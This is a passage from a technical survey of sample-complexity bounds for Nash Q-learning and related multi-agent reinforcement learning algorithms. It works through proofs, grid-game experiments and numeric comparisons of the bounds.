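- if π* uses a global optimum of the true stage game, the players always use global optima there;
- if π* uses a saddle point of the true stage game, the players may use global optima for a while, but once they change to saddle points they never change back.

The prisoner's dilemma from the second section, with its payoffs divided by 5 and γ = 0 again, shows why the weaker condition is useful. Suppose the players have tried every joint action except the one where player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, so both estimates for that joint action are still 1. This untried joint action is the only equilibrium of the estimated game. It is a global optimum but not a saddle point, since player 1 would drop from 1 to 0.21 if player 2 defected. After m more steps, player 2's estimate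 for this joint action falls to 0.01, and mutual defection becomes the only equilibrium, which is a saddle point, as in the true game. This run violates Bowling's requirement but meets the weaker condition, and the estimated values fall from 1 to 0.21 without rising at any step.

Neither condition is easy to check in advance. Bowling points out that even if one stage game has the right type of equilibrium, the next update may produce one that doesn't, and that the players don't know which type the true game has. The abstract of the 2023 journal version describes the same framework and algorithm without mentioning any restriction on the stage games, so anyone citing that version may want to check how it words the assumption.

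### A bound on exploitability

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would satisfy Zehfroosh and Tanner's theorem, which guarantees payoffs, but players who use the algorithm cannot settle on it. The estimate for defecting against a cooperator never falls below its true reward of 1, while the estimate for mutual cooperation falls to 0.61 once the players have tried it m times. From then on, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

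The example suggests a general result that is not in the paper but follows from its lemmas in three steps. The derivation requires that values never rise, so in each state the players must not switch from a saddle point to a global optimum, or between equilibria with different payoffs when no estimate has changed.

**Every entry stays at or above its one-step backup.** With high probability, at every step and for every player and pair,

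Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v̂ᵢ(s′).

This is true at the start because no backup exceeds 1/(1 − γ). While an entry stays the same, its backup can only fall. When the entry changes, its new value is the average of m targets plus ε₁. Each target used the value estimates from the time of its visit, which the players had fixed before they saw the next state. These estimates may change within the batch, so the targets are not independent draws from one distribution, and the basic form of Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. But Strehl and colleagues note that the same kind of bound holds for online samples that form a martingale, a sequence in which each error averages zero given everything before it. With the same m, the average is therefore less than ε₁ below the mean of the expected targets. Since values never rise, each expected target was at least as high as the current backup,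 and the added ε₁ makes up for the sampling error.

**No deviator can earn more than v̂ᵢ.** Suppose the players stop learning at step t, and player i may then do anything while the other player keeps to πₜ, the policies given by the current equilibria. In each state s, no action gives player i an expected estimate above v̂ᵢ(s), because πₜ is an equilibrium of the stage game. By the first step of the proof, the true reward plus the discounted v̂ᵢ of the next state is therefore also at most v̂ᵢ(s) on average. Applying this n times shows that player i's expected discounted rewards over n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected v̂ᵢ of the state it then reaches, are at most v̂ᵢ(s). The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so player i's total expected discounted reward is at most v̂ᵢ(s).

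**A player who doesn't deviate earns nearly v̂ᵢ.** The proof of the three-condition theorem shows that a player's true value is at least v̂ᵢ(sₜ) − 2ε − 2v_max p, where p is the probability of an update or escape event within the next H steps. The same bound holds if the players stop learning and keep to πₜ, because they play exactly as the learning players would until an update or escape event occurs. So if p is below ε/(2v_max), each player earns at least v̂ᵢ(sₜ) − 3ε.

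Together, these steps show that no player can gain more than 3ε by deviating from πₜ, starting from the current state. This holds at all but the same number of steps, of order SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), with the same probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The argument does not involve π*, so it does not use optimism. In the stag hunt, the bound holds for players who hunt hares forever, because neither can gain by hunting the stag alone, even though both would earn more in the other equilibrium.

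This guarantee is weaker than one for an algorithm that stops and returns an ε-Nash equilibrium. It applies only to play from the players' current state, and their policies may earn much less than v̂ᵢ in states they are unlikely to reach from there. The players also can't tell which steps are bad. If N is the bound on bad steps, they could draw one step at random from the first N/x and keep the policies from that step. With probability at least 1 − x − 2δ, these policies would be a 3ε-Nash equilibrium, but only for play that starts in the state the players were in at that step.

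## The bound in numbers and in the grid-game experiments

The bound on delayed Nash Q-learning grows as 1/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), so it can become very large even for a small game. Zehfroosh and Tanner ran their algorithm on two grid games from Hu and Wellman's 2003 article and reported how many steps it took, so the bound can be compared with actual runs.

### Two games on a small board

Two players move on a three-by-three grid, with cells numbered 1 to 9 from the bottom left. Player 1 starts in cell 1 and player 2 in cell 3, the two bottom corners. At each step, both choose up, down, left or right. If they try to enter the same cell, both return to their previous cells, unless the cell is a goal they share. In Zehfroosh and Tanner's version, a player earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 for every other move, and the game ends as soon as either player reaches its goal.

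In the first game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start, and all moves are deterministic. In the second game, both players share a goal, the middle cell of the top row, and moving up from either starting cell succeeds with probability 1/2.

Hu and Wellman found that plain Nash Q-learning consistently converged in the first game and sometimes failed in the second. In both games, the stage games that arose during learning violated their conditions for convergence. They connected the difference in results to the number of equilibrium Q-functions, which is one in the first game and three in the second. They also found that players were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash Q-learning than with single-agent Q-learning, and that both players did better if at least one of them used Nash Q-learning.

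Zehfroosh and Tanner count two equilibria in the second game rather than three, and they cite Hu and Wellman for a convergence rate of 79%, which does not appear in the original abstract. A calculation of the first move suggests that one of the three equilibria is mixed, which would make the two counts compatible.

Suppose γ = 0.8 and the players take shortest routes that avoid each other after the first move. A player who reaches the goal on the third move gets 0.8² = 0.64. If one player moves sideways into the bottom middle cell while the other tries to go up, the first gets 0.64 and the second 0.32, since a player who fails to move up arrives too late. If both move sideways, they bounce back and start again, so their payoffs depend on what they expect to do next time:

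| Player 1, player 2 | If player 1 goes sideways and player 2 up next time | If both randomise next time |
|---|---|---|
| sideways, sideways | 0.512, 0.256 | 0.265, 0.265 |
| sideways, up | 0.640, 0.320 | 0.640, 0.320 |
| up, sideways | 0.320, 0.640 | 0.320, 0.640 |
| up, up | 0.448, 0.384 | 0.386, 0.386 |

Two of the three equilibria have fixed actions, with a different player going sideways in each. In the third, each player goes sideways with probability 0.82 and has an expected payoff of 0.33.

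With the expectations in the middle column, "sideways, up" is the only equilibrium. Either player would lose at least 0.064 by deviating alone, so it remains an equilibrium under any errors below 0.032. It is not a global optimum, because player 2 would get 0.64 if the roles were reversed, and it is not a saddle point, because player 1 drops to 0.512 if player 2 also goes sideways. With the expectations in the last column, all three equilibria are available, and players who choose different ones may collide repeatedly.

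### A test with batches of 50

Zehfroosh and Tanner ran delayed Nash Q-learning 50 times on each game, with γ = 0.8, m = 50 and ε = 0.06. It converged to a Nash equilibrium in every run, after an average of 445,640 steps in the first game and 485,460 in the second.

The players cannot share a cell, so the board has 9 × 8 = 72 states. Each state has 4 × 4 = 16 joint actions, which makes 1,152 pairs of a state and a joint action. The game is already over in 15 of the states in the first game and 16 in the second, which leaves 912 and 896 pairs to learn about. Each of these pairs is visited on average about 490 times in the first game and 540 times in the second, or roughly ten batches of 50 visits.

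### What the theorem requires

The algorithm takes ε₁ as an input, not ε, so the reported 0.06 could be either. If it is ε, then ε₁ = (1 − γ)ε/3 = 0.2 × 0.06/3 = 0.004. With δ = 0.05, the formulas from the previous section give

κ = 1,152/(0.2 × 0.004) = 1,440,000,

m = ln(6 × 1,152 × 2,880,001/0.05)/(2 × 0.004² × 0.2²) = 26.71/0.00000128, or about 20.9 million.

The rest follows from the coin-tossing argument, with the same Chernoff bound as in the earlier example:

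| Quantity | If 0.06 is ε | If 0.06 is ε₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| ε | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| κ | 1,440,000 | 96,000 |
| Batch size m | 20.9 million | 83,341 |
| Escape events, 4mκ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Block length H | 23 | 9 |
| Chance of an event per block, at least | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| Bad steps, at most | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| Guaranteed shortfall, 4ε | 0.24 | 3.6 |

At a million steps per second, 9.2 × 10¹⁷ steps would take about 29,000 years. The test runs would have ended before the players completed one batch of 20.9 million.

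Even after this many steps, the guarantee would be weak, because the permitted shortfall of 0.24 is three-quarters of the 0.32 that the player who goes up can expect in the second game. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.06, the players need ε = 0.015, which raises the bound to about 3 × 10²⁰ steps. If 0.06 is ε₁, the bound guarantees nothing, because the permitted shortfall is 3.6 and no player can earn more than 1.

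For ε = 0.06, the order-of-growth formula SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) gives 3.5 × 10¹³. The full calculation gives a number about 27,000 times larger because it includes the constants and logarithms that the formula omits.

### Where the gap comes from

For ε = 0.06, the bound is about two trillion times the average number of steps in the first game. That ratio is the product of three others:

| Factor | Theorem | Test | Ratio |
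|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per batch | 20.9 million | 50 | 417,000 |
| Batches | 5.76 million | at most 8,900 | 650 |
| Steps per visit counted | 7,667 | 1 | 7,667 |

The theorem's batches are large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for targets that vary anywhere between 0 and 5. In the first game, a joint action always has the same result, so one visit gives the exact target for the current estimates. With m = 1, the players would have learned as much from one visit as they did from 50. In the second game, only moves up from the starting cells are random, which affects at most 55 of the 896 pairs.

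Covering every attempted update, up to 6.6 billion of them, makes m only 6.5 times as large as covering a single attempt with a failure probability of δ/3, because the logarithm increases from 4.1 to 26.7.

The theorem allows so many batches because it covers the case where an entry falls from 5 to 0 in 1,250 drops of 0.004 each. Early drops are much larger. When a move earns nothing and the next state is still worth 5, the target is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and each further round multiplies the estimate by about 0.8. Ten rounds bring it to 0.54, close to the 0.512 that a player in the first game gets for reaching its goal on the fourth move. This fits the average of about ten batches per pair.

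The last factor arises because the theorem allows the chance of an update or escape event to be as low as 0.006 in 23 steps. On a board that a player can cross in four moves, optimistic players are likely to find unfamiliar pairs much sooner than that.

Knowing more about the game lowers the bound. If rewards count only until the game ends, no value exceeds 1, and the players can start every entry at 1 instead of 5. With this limit, m is about 784,000 and the total is about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, a thousandth of the original bound.

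The ratio of two trillion is only a rough comparison, since the theorem bounds the number of bad steps, while the test measured the average time to convergence. The theorem also covers games designed to be as hard as possible for the algorithm, and the two grid games were not designed that way.

### Success outside the conditions

The test confirms that convergence does not require the conditions on stage games. It is weaker evidence for Zehfroosh and Tanner's suggestion that delayed Nash Q-learning degrades more gracefully than plain Nash Q-learning when the conditions fail.

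If the new algorithm also converged 79% of the time in the second game, the probability of 50 successes in a row would be about 1 in 130,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But Zehfroosh and Tanner took the 79% from the earlier work and did not rerun the older method with their own settings. The improvement could therefore come from the batches, the high starting values, a longer run or a different way of choosing between equilibria.

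Fifty successes also don't rule out occasional failures. An algorithm that fails in 5.8% of runs would still succeed in every run in about one of every 20 sets of 50.

A run that converges in the second game may still fail the theorem's criterion, depending on π*. If player 1 goes sideways and player 2 goes up, player 2 gets 0.32 less than in the equilibrium with the roles reversed, which is more than the permitted 0.24.

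The experiments use two boards of the same size and one setting for γ, m and ε, so they don't measure how the number of steps grows with the number of states or as ε shrinks. Neither board has a state that takes a long and precise sequence of joint actions to reach, which is where optimistic exploration is most needed.

### Choosing m in practice

The theoretical m is too large to use in practice, so a practitioner has to choose it some other way. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) describes a similar choice in tests that included a four-by-four grid with two agents. Its method learns policies and then checks them in a separate verification phase, for which a formula prescribes the number of samples per state-action pair. The experiments set this number directly to 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 samples determine a single probability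 to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, but this guarantee does not cover all the pairs together.

For delayed Nash Q-learning, the spread of the targets is a better guide than their possible range. If the targets for a pair have standard deviation σ, the average of m targets has a standard error of σ/√m. Requiring ε₁ to be at least z standard errors gives

m = (zσ/ε₁)².

In the second game, suppose player 2 tries to go up while player 1 goes sideways. With correct values for the next states, player 2's target is 0.64 or 0 with equal probability, so σ = 0.32. If ε₁ = 0.06 and m = 50, ε₁ is 1.3 standard errors, and about one batch in ten averages more than 0.06 too low. Making ε₁ equal to 4 standard errors (z = 4) requires an m of about 455. With 55 random pairs, two players and ten batches each, the chance that any of the 1,100 attempts falls short by more than ε₁ is then about 3.5%. This is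 an approximation rather than a guarantee, since it assumes that averages are roughly normal and that other random pairs have a similar spread.

Setting m too small is worse than setting it too large, which only wastes time. The algorithm never raises an entry, so if a small batch happens to push one below its true value, later data cannot correct it. A practical approach is to estimate σ from a trial run, set m from the pair with the largest spread, and then repeat the whole experiment with m doubled. If the resulting policies are clearly less exploitable, the original m was too small.

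### Measuring exploitability

Stable tables are not evidence of an equilibrium. Suppose the players in the first game set ε₁ = 0.6, so that an update requires the target to differ from the current estimate by at least 1.2. A move that earns nothing has a target of 4 at first, only 1 below the starting estimate of 5, so its estimate never changes. The estimate for reaching a goal, however, falls to 1.6. The tables soon settle, and the players avoid their goals forever, although either could earn about 0.51 by walking to its goal if the other stayed out of the way.

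Exploitability shows such failures directly. If the rules of the game are known, one can compute it by freezing both policies and treating each player's opponent as part of the environment. Finding each player's best reply is then a one-player problem that value iteration can solve.

On the grid, each one-player problem has at most 57 states and four actions. With γ = 0.8, 31 rounds of value iteration reduce an error of 1 to less than 0.001. If both players in the second game always go sideways from the start, they collide forever and earn 0. Either could earn 0.32 by going up instead, so the exploitability is 0.32 even if neither table is changing.

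If the rules are unknown, one can train a new single-agent learner against the frozen policy. Its gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better deviation may exist. A small gain therefore suggests low exploitability only if the learner had enough time and data to find a good reply.

The deviating player must also be free to use more information than the policies being tested. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) plots the exact gain from deviating during training in a six-step, two-player game, averaged over eight runs. The deviator can use the full history even when the learned policies use only a short window of it.

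For a three-by-three grid with a narrow passage, the same paper plots the players' total reward instead. Each player prefers the other to yield at the passage, much as each prefers the other to go up in Hu and Wellman's second game. A high total shows that the players get through efficiently, but one of them might still gain by refusing to yield.

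## A bound without conditions on the stage games

The proof for delayed Nash Q-learning restricts the stage games because it compares the estimates with one particular equilibrium and relies on values that never rise. In 2021 Liu and colleagues showed that neither is necessary when play is divided into episodes of H steps. Their algorithm, Multi-Nash-VI, finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of any general-sum game in about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. Like Nash Q-learning, it values each state by an equilibrium of the stage game there, but it recomputes all its estimates before every episode instead of adjusting one entry after every step.

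### One backward pass per episode

For each step, state and joint action, the algorithm counts how often the players took that action in that state and how often each next state followed. It uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities, P̂. Rewards are deterministic, so a single visit reveals them. The algorithm also keeps an upper estimate Uᵢ(s, a) and a lower estimate Lᵢ(s, a) for each player i at every step, state and joint action. Before each episode, it computes these estimates as follows.

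1. Start at the end of the episode, where every value is 0, and work backwards one step at a time.
2. For a state and joint action with t earlier visits at this step, set

   Uᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) uᵢ(s′) + βₜ, but at most H,

   Lᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) lᵢ(s′) − βₜ, but at least 0.

If t = 0, the estimates are H and 0.
3. In each state, find a Nash equilibrium π of the stage game whose payoffs are the upper estimates. The state's values uᵢ(s) and lᵢ(s) are the averages of Uᵢ(s, a) and Lᵢ(s, a) over actions a drawn from π.
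4. After reaching the first step, play one episode with these policies and update the counts.

The bonus is βₜ = c√(SH²ι/t), where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The gap in an episode is the largest difference uᵢ(s₁) − lᵢ(s₁) over the players i. The algorithm returns the policies from the episode with the smallest gap.

The two firms from the first section show what one step of the pass does. Take the next-to-last period of their undiscounted game, in a strong market. Suppose that the estimated probabilities happen to be exact and that the firms already know the last period's values. The bonuses here are smaller than the theorem requires, but they shrink with the number of visits in the same way:

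| Firm 1, firm 2 | Visits | Bonus | Upper estimates | Lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.32, 1.32 | 1.22, 1.22 |
| hold, cut | 250 | 0.10 | 0.75, 1.35 | 0.55, 1.15 |
| cut, hold | 250 | 0.10 | 1.35, 0.75 | 1.15, 0.55 |
| cut, cut | 250 | 0.10 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.63 |

Under the upper estimates, each firm does better by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut. The market's upper value is 0.83 and its lower value is 0.63. If the firms had also tried the two joint actions in the middle rows 1,000 times, the upper estimate for a firm that cuts alone would be only 1.30. Both holding would then be an equilibrium too, and the upper value could be 1.32.

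### What the two estimates bound

A jump from 0.83 to 1.32 would invalidate the proof for delayed Nash Q-learning, but it is harmless here because the upper estimate does not have to exceed the value of any fixed equilibrium.

Take one episode and the policies π computed for it. Let bᵢ(s) be the most that player i could earn from state s onwards if the others kept to π and player i did whatever it liked. Let vᵢ(s) be what player i earns if it also follows π. The central claim is that, with high probability, in every episode and for every player, step and state,

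uᵢ(s) ≥ bᵢ(s) and lᵢ(s) ≤ vᵢ(s).

The proof is by induction, in the same order as the pass. At the end of the episode all four values are 0. Suppose the claim holds one step later, and write Bᵢ(s, a) for the true reward of a joint action plus the expected bᵢ of the next state. If the cap at H does not apply, then

Uᵢ(s, a) − Bᵢ(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) (uᵢ(s′) − bᵢ(s′)) + Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) bᵢ(s′) + βₜ.

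The first sum is nonnegative by the induction hypothesis. The second is the sampling error in the expected value of bᵢ, and the bonus is large enough to outweigh it. So Uᵢ(s, a) is at least Bᵢ(s, a). The cap preserves this inequality because no player can earn more than H.

The last step goes from joint actions to states, the step for which the proof for delayed Nash Q-learning needed its restrictions. Since π is an equilibrium of the game with payoffs Uᵢ, uᵢ(s) is the highest average payoff player i can get under Uᵢ against the other players' strategies in π. The value bᵢ(s) is the highest average payoff player i can get under Bᵢ against the same strategies. No entry of Bᵢ exceeds the corresponding entry of Uᵢ, and taking the maximum against fixed opponents preserves this order, so bᵢ(s) cannot exceed uᵢ(s).

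The lower estimate is easier because it does not need the equilibrium property. By the same argument with the signs reversed, each Lᵢ(s, a) is at most the true value of taking a and then following π. Averaging both quantities over π gives lᵢ(s) ≤ vᵢ(s).

In the firms' example, the upper value of 0.83 is below the 1.27 that each firm would get if both held. But a firm can get at most 0.73 when its rival cuts, which is all the claim requires.

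At the first step, the claim gives bᵢ(s₁) − vᵢ(s₁) ≤ uᵢ(s₁) − lᵢ(s₁) for every player. The left side is what player i could gain by deviating from π, so the gap on the right side is an upper bound on the exploitability of π. The players can compute this gap, so they can stop early once it falls to ε. In delayed Nash Q-learning, by contrast, they cannot recognise the bad steps.

### Why the bonus contains the number of states

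Hoeffding's inequality would allow a bonus of order H/√t if bᵢ were a fixed function, but bᵢ depends on the policies at later steps, which the algorithm computed from the same data. The sampling error can be much larger for a function that depends on the sample than for a fixed one.

Suppose a joint action leads to each of 72 states with equal probability, and the players have tried it 720 times. If a function chosen in advance is 10 on half the states and 0 on the rest, its sample average is typically off by about 0.19. A function chosen after seeing the samples could be 10 on exactly the states that came up more than 10 times and 0 on the rest, and its sample average would be about 1.25 too high.

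Liu and colleagues therefore choose a bonus that works for all functions from the states to [0, H] at once. Rounding each value to a multiple of a small number η leaves about (H/η)^S functions. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for each of them, so the logarithm of the number of cases grows by S ln(H/η), and the bonus grows from order H/√t to order H√(S/t).

This is the drawback of dropping the conditions. The bonus covers every function that bᵢ could be, whichever equilibrium the players compute and however abruptly it changes with the estimates. The proof doesn't require the solver to choose consistently from one episode to the next, but the players must all follow the same π within an episode. This is easy to arrange when one learner controls them.

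### Why jumps no longer matter

In the third section's game where only player 2 has a choice, player 1 gets a reward of 1 if player 2 goes left and 0 if player 2 goes right, and player 2 is almost indifferent between the two. Nash Q-learning averages player 1's two values to about 0.5.

Multi-Nash-VI never mixes values from different episodes. Suppose that player 1 first chooses between entering this state and taking an alternative worth 0.4, and that the bonuses are already small. In an episode where player 2's computed policy is to go left, entering is worth about 1 to player 1, so player 1 enters and player 2 goes left as computed. In an episode where player 2's computed policy is to go right, player 1 takes the alternative. Both pairs of policies are close to equilibria, although their values differ and the players may alternate between them forever.

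Delayed Nash Q-learning came close to this result. The argument in the fifth section that bounds its exploitability doesn't involve a particular equilibrium either. But it requires that values never rise, because an entry may be an average of old targets. If the next state's value rose, that average would be too low until the players collected a new batch. The backward pass avoids this problem by bringing every entry up to date before anyone acts on it.

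The pass starts from the last step, which exists because episodes are finite. In an infinite-horizon discounted game, a state's value may depend on itself through later visits, and there is no last step to start from. Having a separate policy for each step also helps. In Zinkevich and colleagues' game, value iteration cycles through five policies. This is a problem only for a learner that must find a single stationary policy, because a policy that varies by step can include the cycle.

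The guarantee covers only exploitability, so the players may still miss a better equilibrium. In the third section's game with rows top and bottom, the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 3. Suppose the two joint actions in the top row still carry a bonus of 2 for both players, and those in the bottom row carry almost none. Top then looks better to player 1 in either column, player 2's best reply to top is left, and player 1's upper value is 2. If player 1 can take an alternative worth 2.5 one step earlier, it will, and the players may never return to this game to shrink the bonuses.

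They are still in equilibrium from the starting state, because player 2 would go left in the avoided game, so player 1 could get at most 1 by entering it. Under the ε-or-better criterion, player 1 is 0.5 short of the equilibrium worth 3.

### Adding up the bonuses

The number of episodes follows from how fast the gap shrinks. For a joint action with t earlier visits, the difference between a player's two estimates is at most 2βₜ plus the expected difference at the next state under P̂. Replacing P̂ with the true probabilities adds at most one more βₜ, because the bonus bounds the resulting error for every function with values between 0 and H. Applying this bound at each step, from the last to the first, shows that the gap at the start of an episode is at most the expected sum of 3βₜ over the joint actions the players take in it.

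The actual sum in an episode differs from its expectation, but over K episodes these differences largely cancel and add only about √(H³K). There are at most SAH first visits, made before there is any data, and each adds at most H. Together they add at most H²SA, which does not grow with K.

For the rest, take one step of the episode and one pair of state and joint action that the players visit N times at that step. Its bonuses are proportional to

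1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

There are SA pairs, and their visits at this step add up to K. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread equally, which gives √(SAK). Multiplying by the size of the bonus, H√S, and by the H steps gives the total over all episodes:

Regret(K) is at most of order H√S × √(SAK) × H = √(H⁴S²AK).

Dividing by K gives the average gap, and the smallest gap cannot exceed the average. The returned policies therefore have exploitability at most ε once K is of order H⁴S²A/ε². Two of the four powers of H come from the range of the values and two from the number of steps. One factor of S comes from the number of pairs and the other from the bonus.

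### The bound in numbers

Take a game of the same size as the grid games, with S = 72 states and A = 16 joint actions. Let an episode last H = 10 steps and let ε = 0.5, which is 5% of the largest possible value. Then

H⁴S²A/ε² = 10,000 × 5,184 × 16/0.25, or about 3.3 billion episodes.

A standard bound on the total error of an estimated distribution supplies the constants and logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the absolute errors in the probabilities of S outcomes, estimated from t samples, add up to at most √(2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ′))/t). For values between 0 and H, the error in the expected value is at most H/2 times that total. Dividing δ = 0.05 among every step, pair and possible number of visits gives a bonus of about 66/√t. The sum in the previous section becomes about 135,000√K, and the average gap reaches 0.5 after about 72 billion episodes, 22 times the first figure.

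A bonus of 66/√t exceeds 10, the highest value in the game, until the players have tried a joint action 44 times in the same state at the same step. It falls to 0.1 after about 436,000 tries.

In the grid games, a player earns at most 1 per episode. The values and bonuses are then a tenth as large, so the same 72 billion episodes, or 7 × 10¹¹ steps, guarantee ε = 0.05. With the same limit on values, the bound for delayed Nash Q-learning was 9 × 10¹⁴ steps for a permitted shortfall of 0.24. The comparison is rough, because one theorem bounds the exploitability of an output policy in ten-step episodes and the other bounds the number of steps with low payoffs in discounted play. Still, the data requirement grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, which makes a large difference when ε is small.

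This approach needs less data but more computation. Each pass solves 720 stage games, one for every state and step. With one pass per episode, 72 billion episodes require about 5 × 10¹³ equilibria, and finding even one can be hard. The players could avoid most of this work by repeating the pass only when some joint action's count has doubled since the last pass. Bonuses would then be at most √2 times as large as with fresh counts, which would at most double the number of episodes, but the number of passes would fall below half a million.

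### Savings available only in zero-sum games

For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues reduce the leading term of the bound to H³SA/ε², removing a factor of S and a factor of H.

The factor of S disappears because a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value function. This function is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality covers it with a bonus of order H/√t. It always lies between the upper and lower estimates, and a best-reply value can differ from it by at most the gap between those estimates. The algorithm covers this difference with a second bonus equal to c/H times the expected gap at the next step. Over H steps, the second bonus inflates the gap by a factor of at most about (1 + c/H)ᴴ, which is below eᶜ.

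A general-sum game has no such reference point. In the two-firm example, the value when both firms hold, 1.27, was well above the upper estimate of 0.83, so the gap did not measure the distance to that value. The factor of H comes from a bonus based on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its range. Liu and colleagues state that neither technique applies to their multiplayer algorithm.

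Comparing only the leading terms overstates the saving unless ε is small, because the zero-sum bound has another term of order H³S²A/ε. With the numbers above, the leading term is 4.6 million episodes and the other is 166 million, so the total is about a twentieth of 3.3 billion rather than a 720th.

### Linear features instead of tables

A bound that grows with S is useless if the state is a position in space or a vector of prices. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023), in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the tables with features. A known function φ maps each state and joint action to d numbers, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these numbers, with unknown coefficients. The tabular case is the special case where d = SA and each feature marks a single pair of state and joint action.

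Their algorithm, Nash Q-learning with optimistic value iteration, also works backwards before each episode. At each step it uses regularised least squares to fit a weight vector wᵢ that predicts player i's reward plus the upper value of the next state. The upper estimate is

Uᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ·φ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), but at most H,

where β is of order dH. The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier visits at that step. With one feature per pair, the square root is 1/√(1 + t), so the bonus shrinks with visits as before. With fewer features, a visit to one pair also reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. The players follow a Nash equilibrium of the upper estimates.

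The theorem bounds the Nash regret after K episodes by order √(d³H⁵K), so the average regret falls to ε after about d³H⁵/ε² episodes. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo describe the policies as performing "on average as an ε-Nash equilibrium". This description applies to the whole sequence of policies. For example, if H = 10 and the average regret is 0.5, one episode in twenty could have an exploitability of 10 and the rest none. The policies may also switch between equilibria indefinitely.

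The algorithm computes no lower estimates, so it cannot identify the episode with the best policies. A user who wants a single policy has to draw one at random, as in the second section, or add lower estimates like those of Multi-Nash-VI.

For S = 72, A = 16, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the linear bound is lower than the tabular bound if the game has 20 features or fewer. With one feature per state-action pair, the linear bound becomes H⁵S³A³/ε², or about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, which is 184,320 times the tabular bound.

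The bound is also larger by a factor of H than the single-agent result it adapts, which needs d³H⁴/ε² episodes. The extra factor comes from a loose step in the proof, although Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo attribute it to the need to learn an equilibrium. Their bound on the gap between a player's upper estimate and the true value in an episode sums bonuses without a cap, so it can reach 2βH, which is of order dH². The random fluctuations around it then contribute √(d²H⁵K) to the regret. But no upper estimate exceeds H and no true value is below 0, so the gap is never more than H. If the proof caps the bound at H, the fluctuations contribute only √(H³K). The largest remaining term is √(d³H⁴K), the same as for one agent.

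### Equilibrium values and the linear proof

The same proof has a more serious difficulty. The least-squares targets are the next states' upper values, which depend on the data, so the bonus must cover every value function that could arise, as in the tabular case. Rounding each state's value separately no longer works, because there may be infinitely many states.

For one agent, the value functions have few parameters, namely the d weights and the entries of Λ. If two sets of parameters are close, their maxima are also close, so a finite grid over the parameters is enough. The logarithm of the grid's size is of order d², which leads to a β of order dH.

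A Nash value need not change continuously with the parameters. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo therefore write player i's equilibrium value as a maximum over its own actions against the others' policies π₋ᵢ. The lemma then shows that two such maxima under the same π₋ᵢ differ by no more than the payoffs do. The comparison is correct, but π₋ᵢ depends on the data because it comes from the equilibrium of the estimated stage games. The grid covers all the value functions for one fixed π₋ᵢ, but the algorithm may use a different π₋ᵢ in every episode.

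In the game where only player 2 chooses, two sets of estimates can give player 1 the same weights and differ by 0.002 for player 2. Player 2 goes left under one set and right under the other, which changes player 1's value from 1 to 0. No grid point for player 1's weights is close to both of the resulting value functions.

The conclusion still holds if the number of states is at most of order d². One can then round the values state by state, as Liu and colleagues do, and β is still large enough to cover the logarithm of the number of cases. The tabular case with d = SA meets this condition, but games with continuous states don't.

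*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) avoids the problem by rounding the estimated payoff functions to the nearest point of a finite grid before computing an equilibrium. The problem arises even in a zero-sum game, because the upper and lower estimates together form a general-sum stage game, and the paper shows that two such games with nearly equal payoffs can have equilibrium values more than 1 apart. If rounding changes no payoff by more than η, an equilibrium of the rounded game is a 2η-approximate equilibrium of the original. Equilibrium values may still jump between grid points, but there are only finitely many grid points to cover.

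The paper uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by opting out of a joint random choice before it is made. The same argument works for Nash equilibria. For n players in the linear setting, the grid must cover n weight vectors and one shared matrix Λ, so the logarithm of its size is of order d² + nd. The solver must also follow a fixed rule, so that each grid point determines one equilibrium in every state. If n is at most d, β can stay at order dH. Setting η = 1/(HK) makes the total effect of rounding on the regret negligible. With this change to the algorithm, the published rate also holds for infinitely many states.

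### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Liu and colleagues left open whether a general-sum algorithm's episode count could be proportional to S instead of S². Later extensions of their method have kept the original rate.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, consider players who each have several rewards, such as profit and safety. Once each player has fixed weights for its rewards, the problem is an ordinary stochastic game. In a revision from October 2026, their version of optimistic Nash value iteration needs H⁴S²A/ε² episodes and assumes an exact equilibrium solver. Their regret bound of H²S√(AT) agrees with the √(H³S²AT) that Liu and colleagues give, because T is the number of episodes in the first bound and the number of steps in the second.

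*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to players who guard against errors in the model. Each player evaluates a policy under the worst transition probabilities within a given distance of the true ones. The algorithm keeps upper and lower estimates and replaces each expected next value with the worst-case expectation over those probabilities. The induction still works because raising the values of the next states cannot lower the worst-case expectation.

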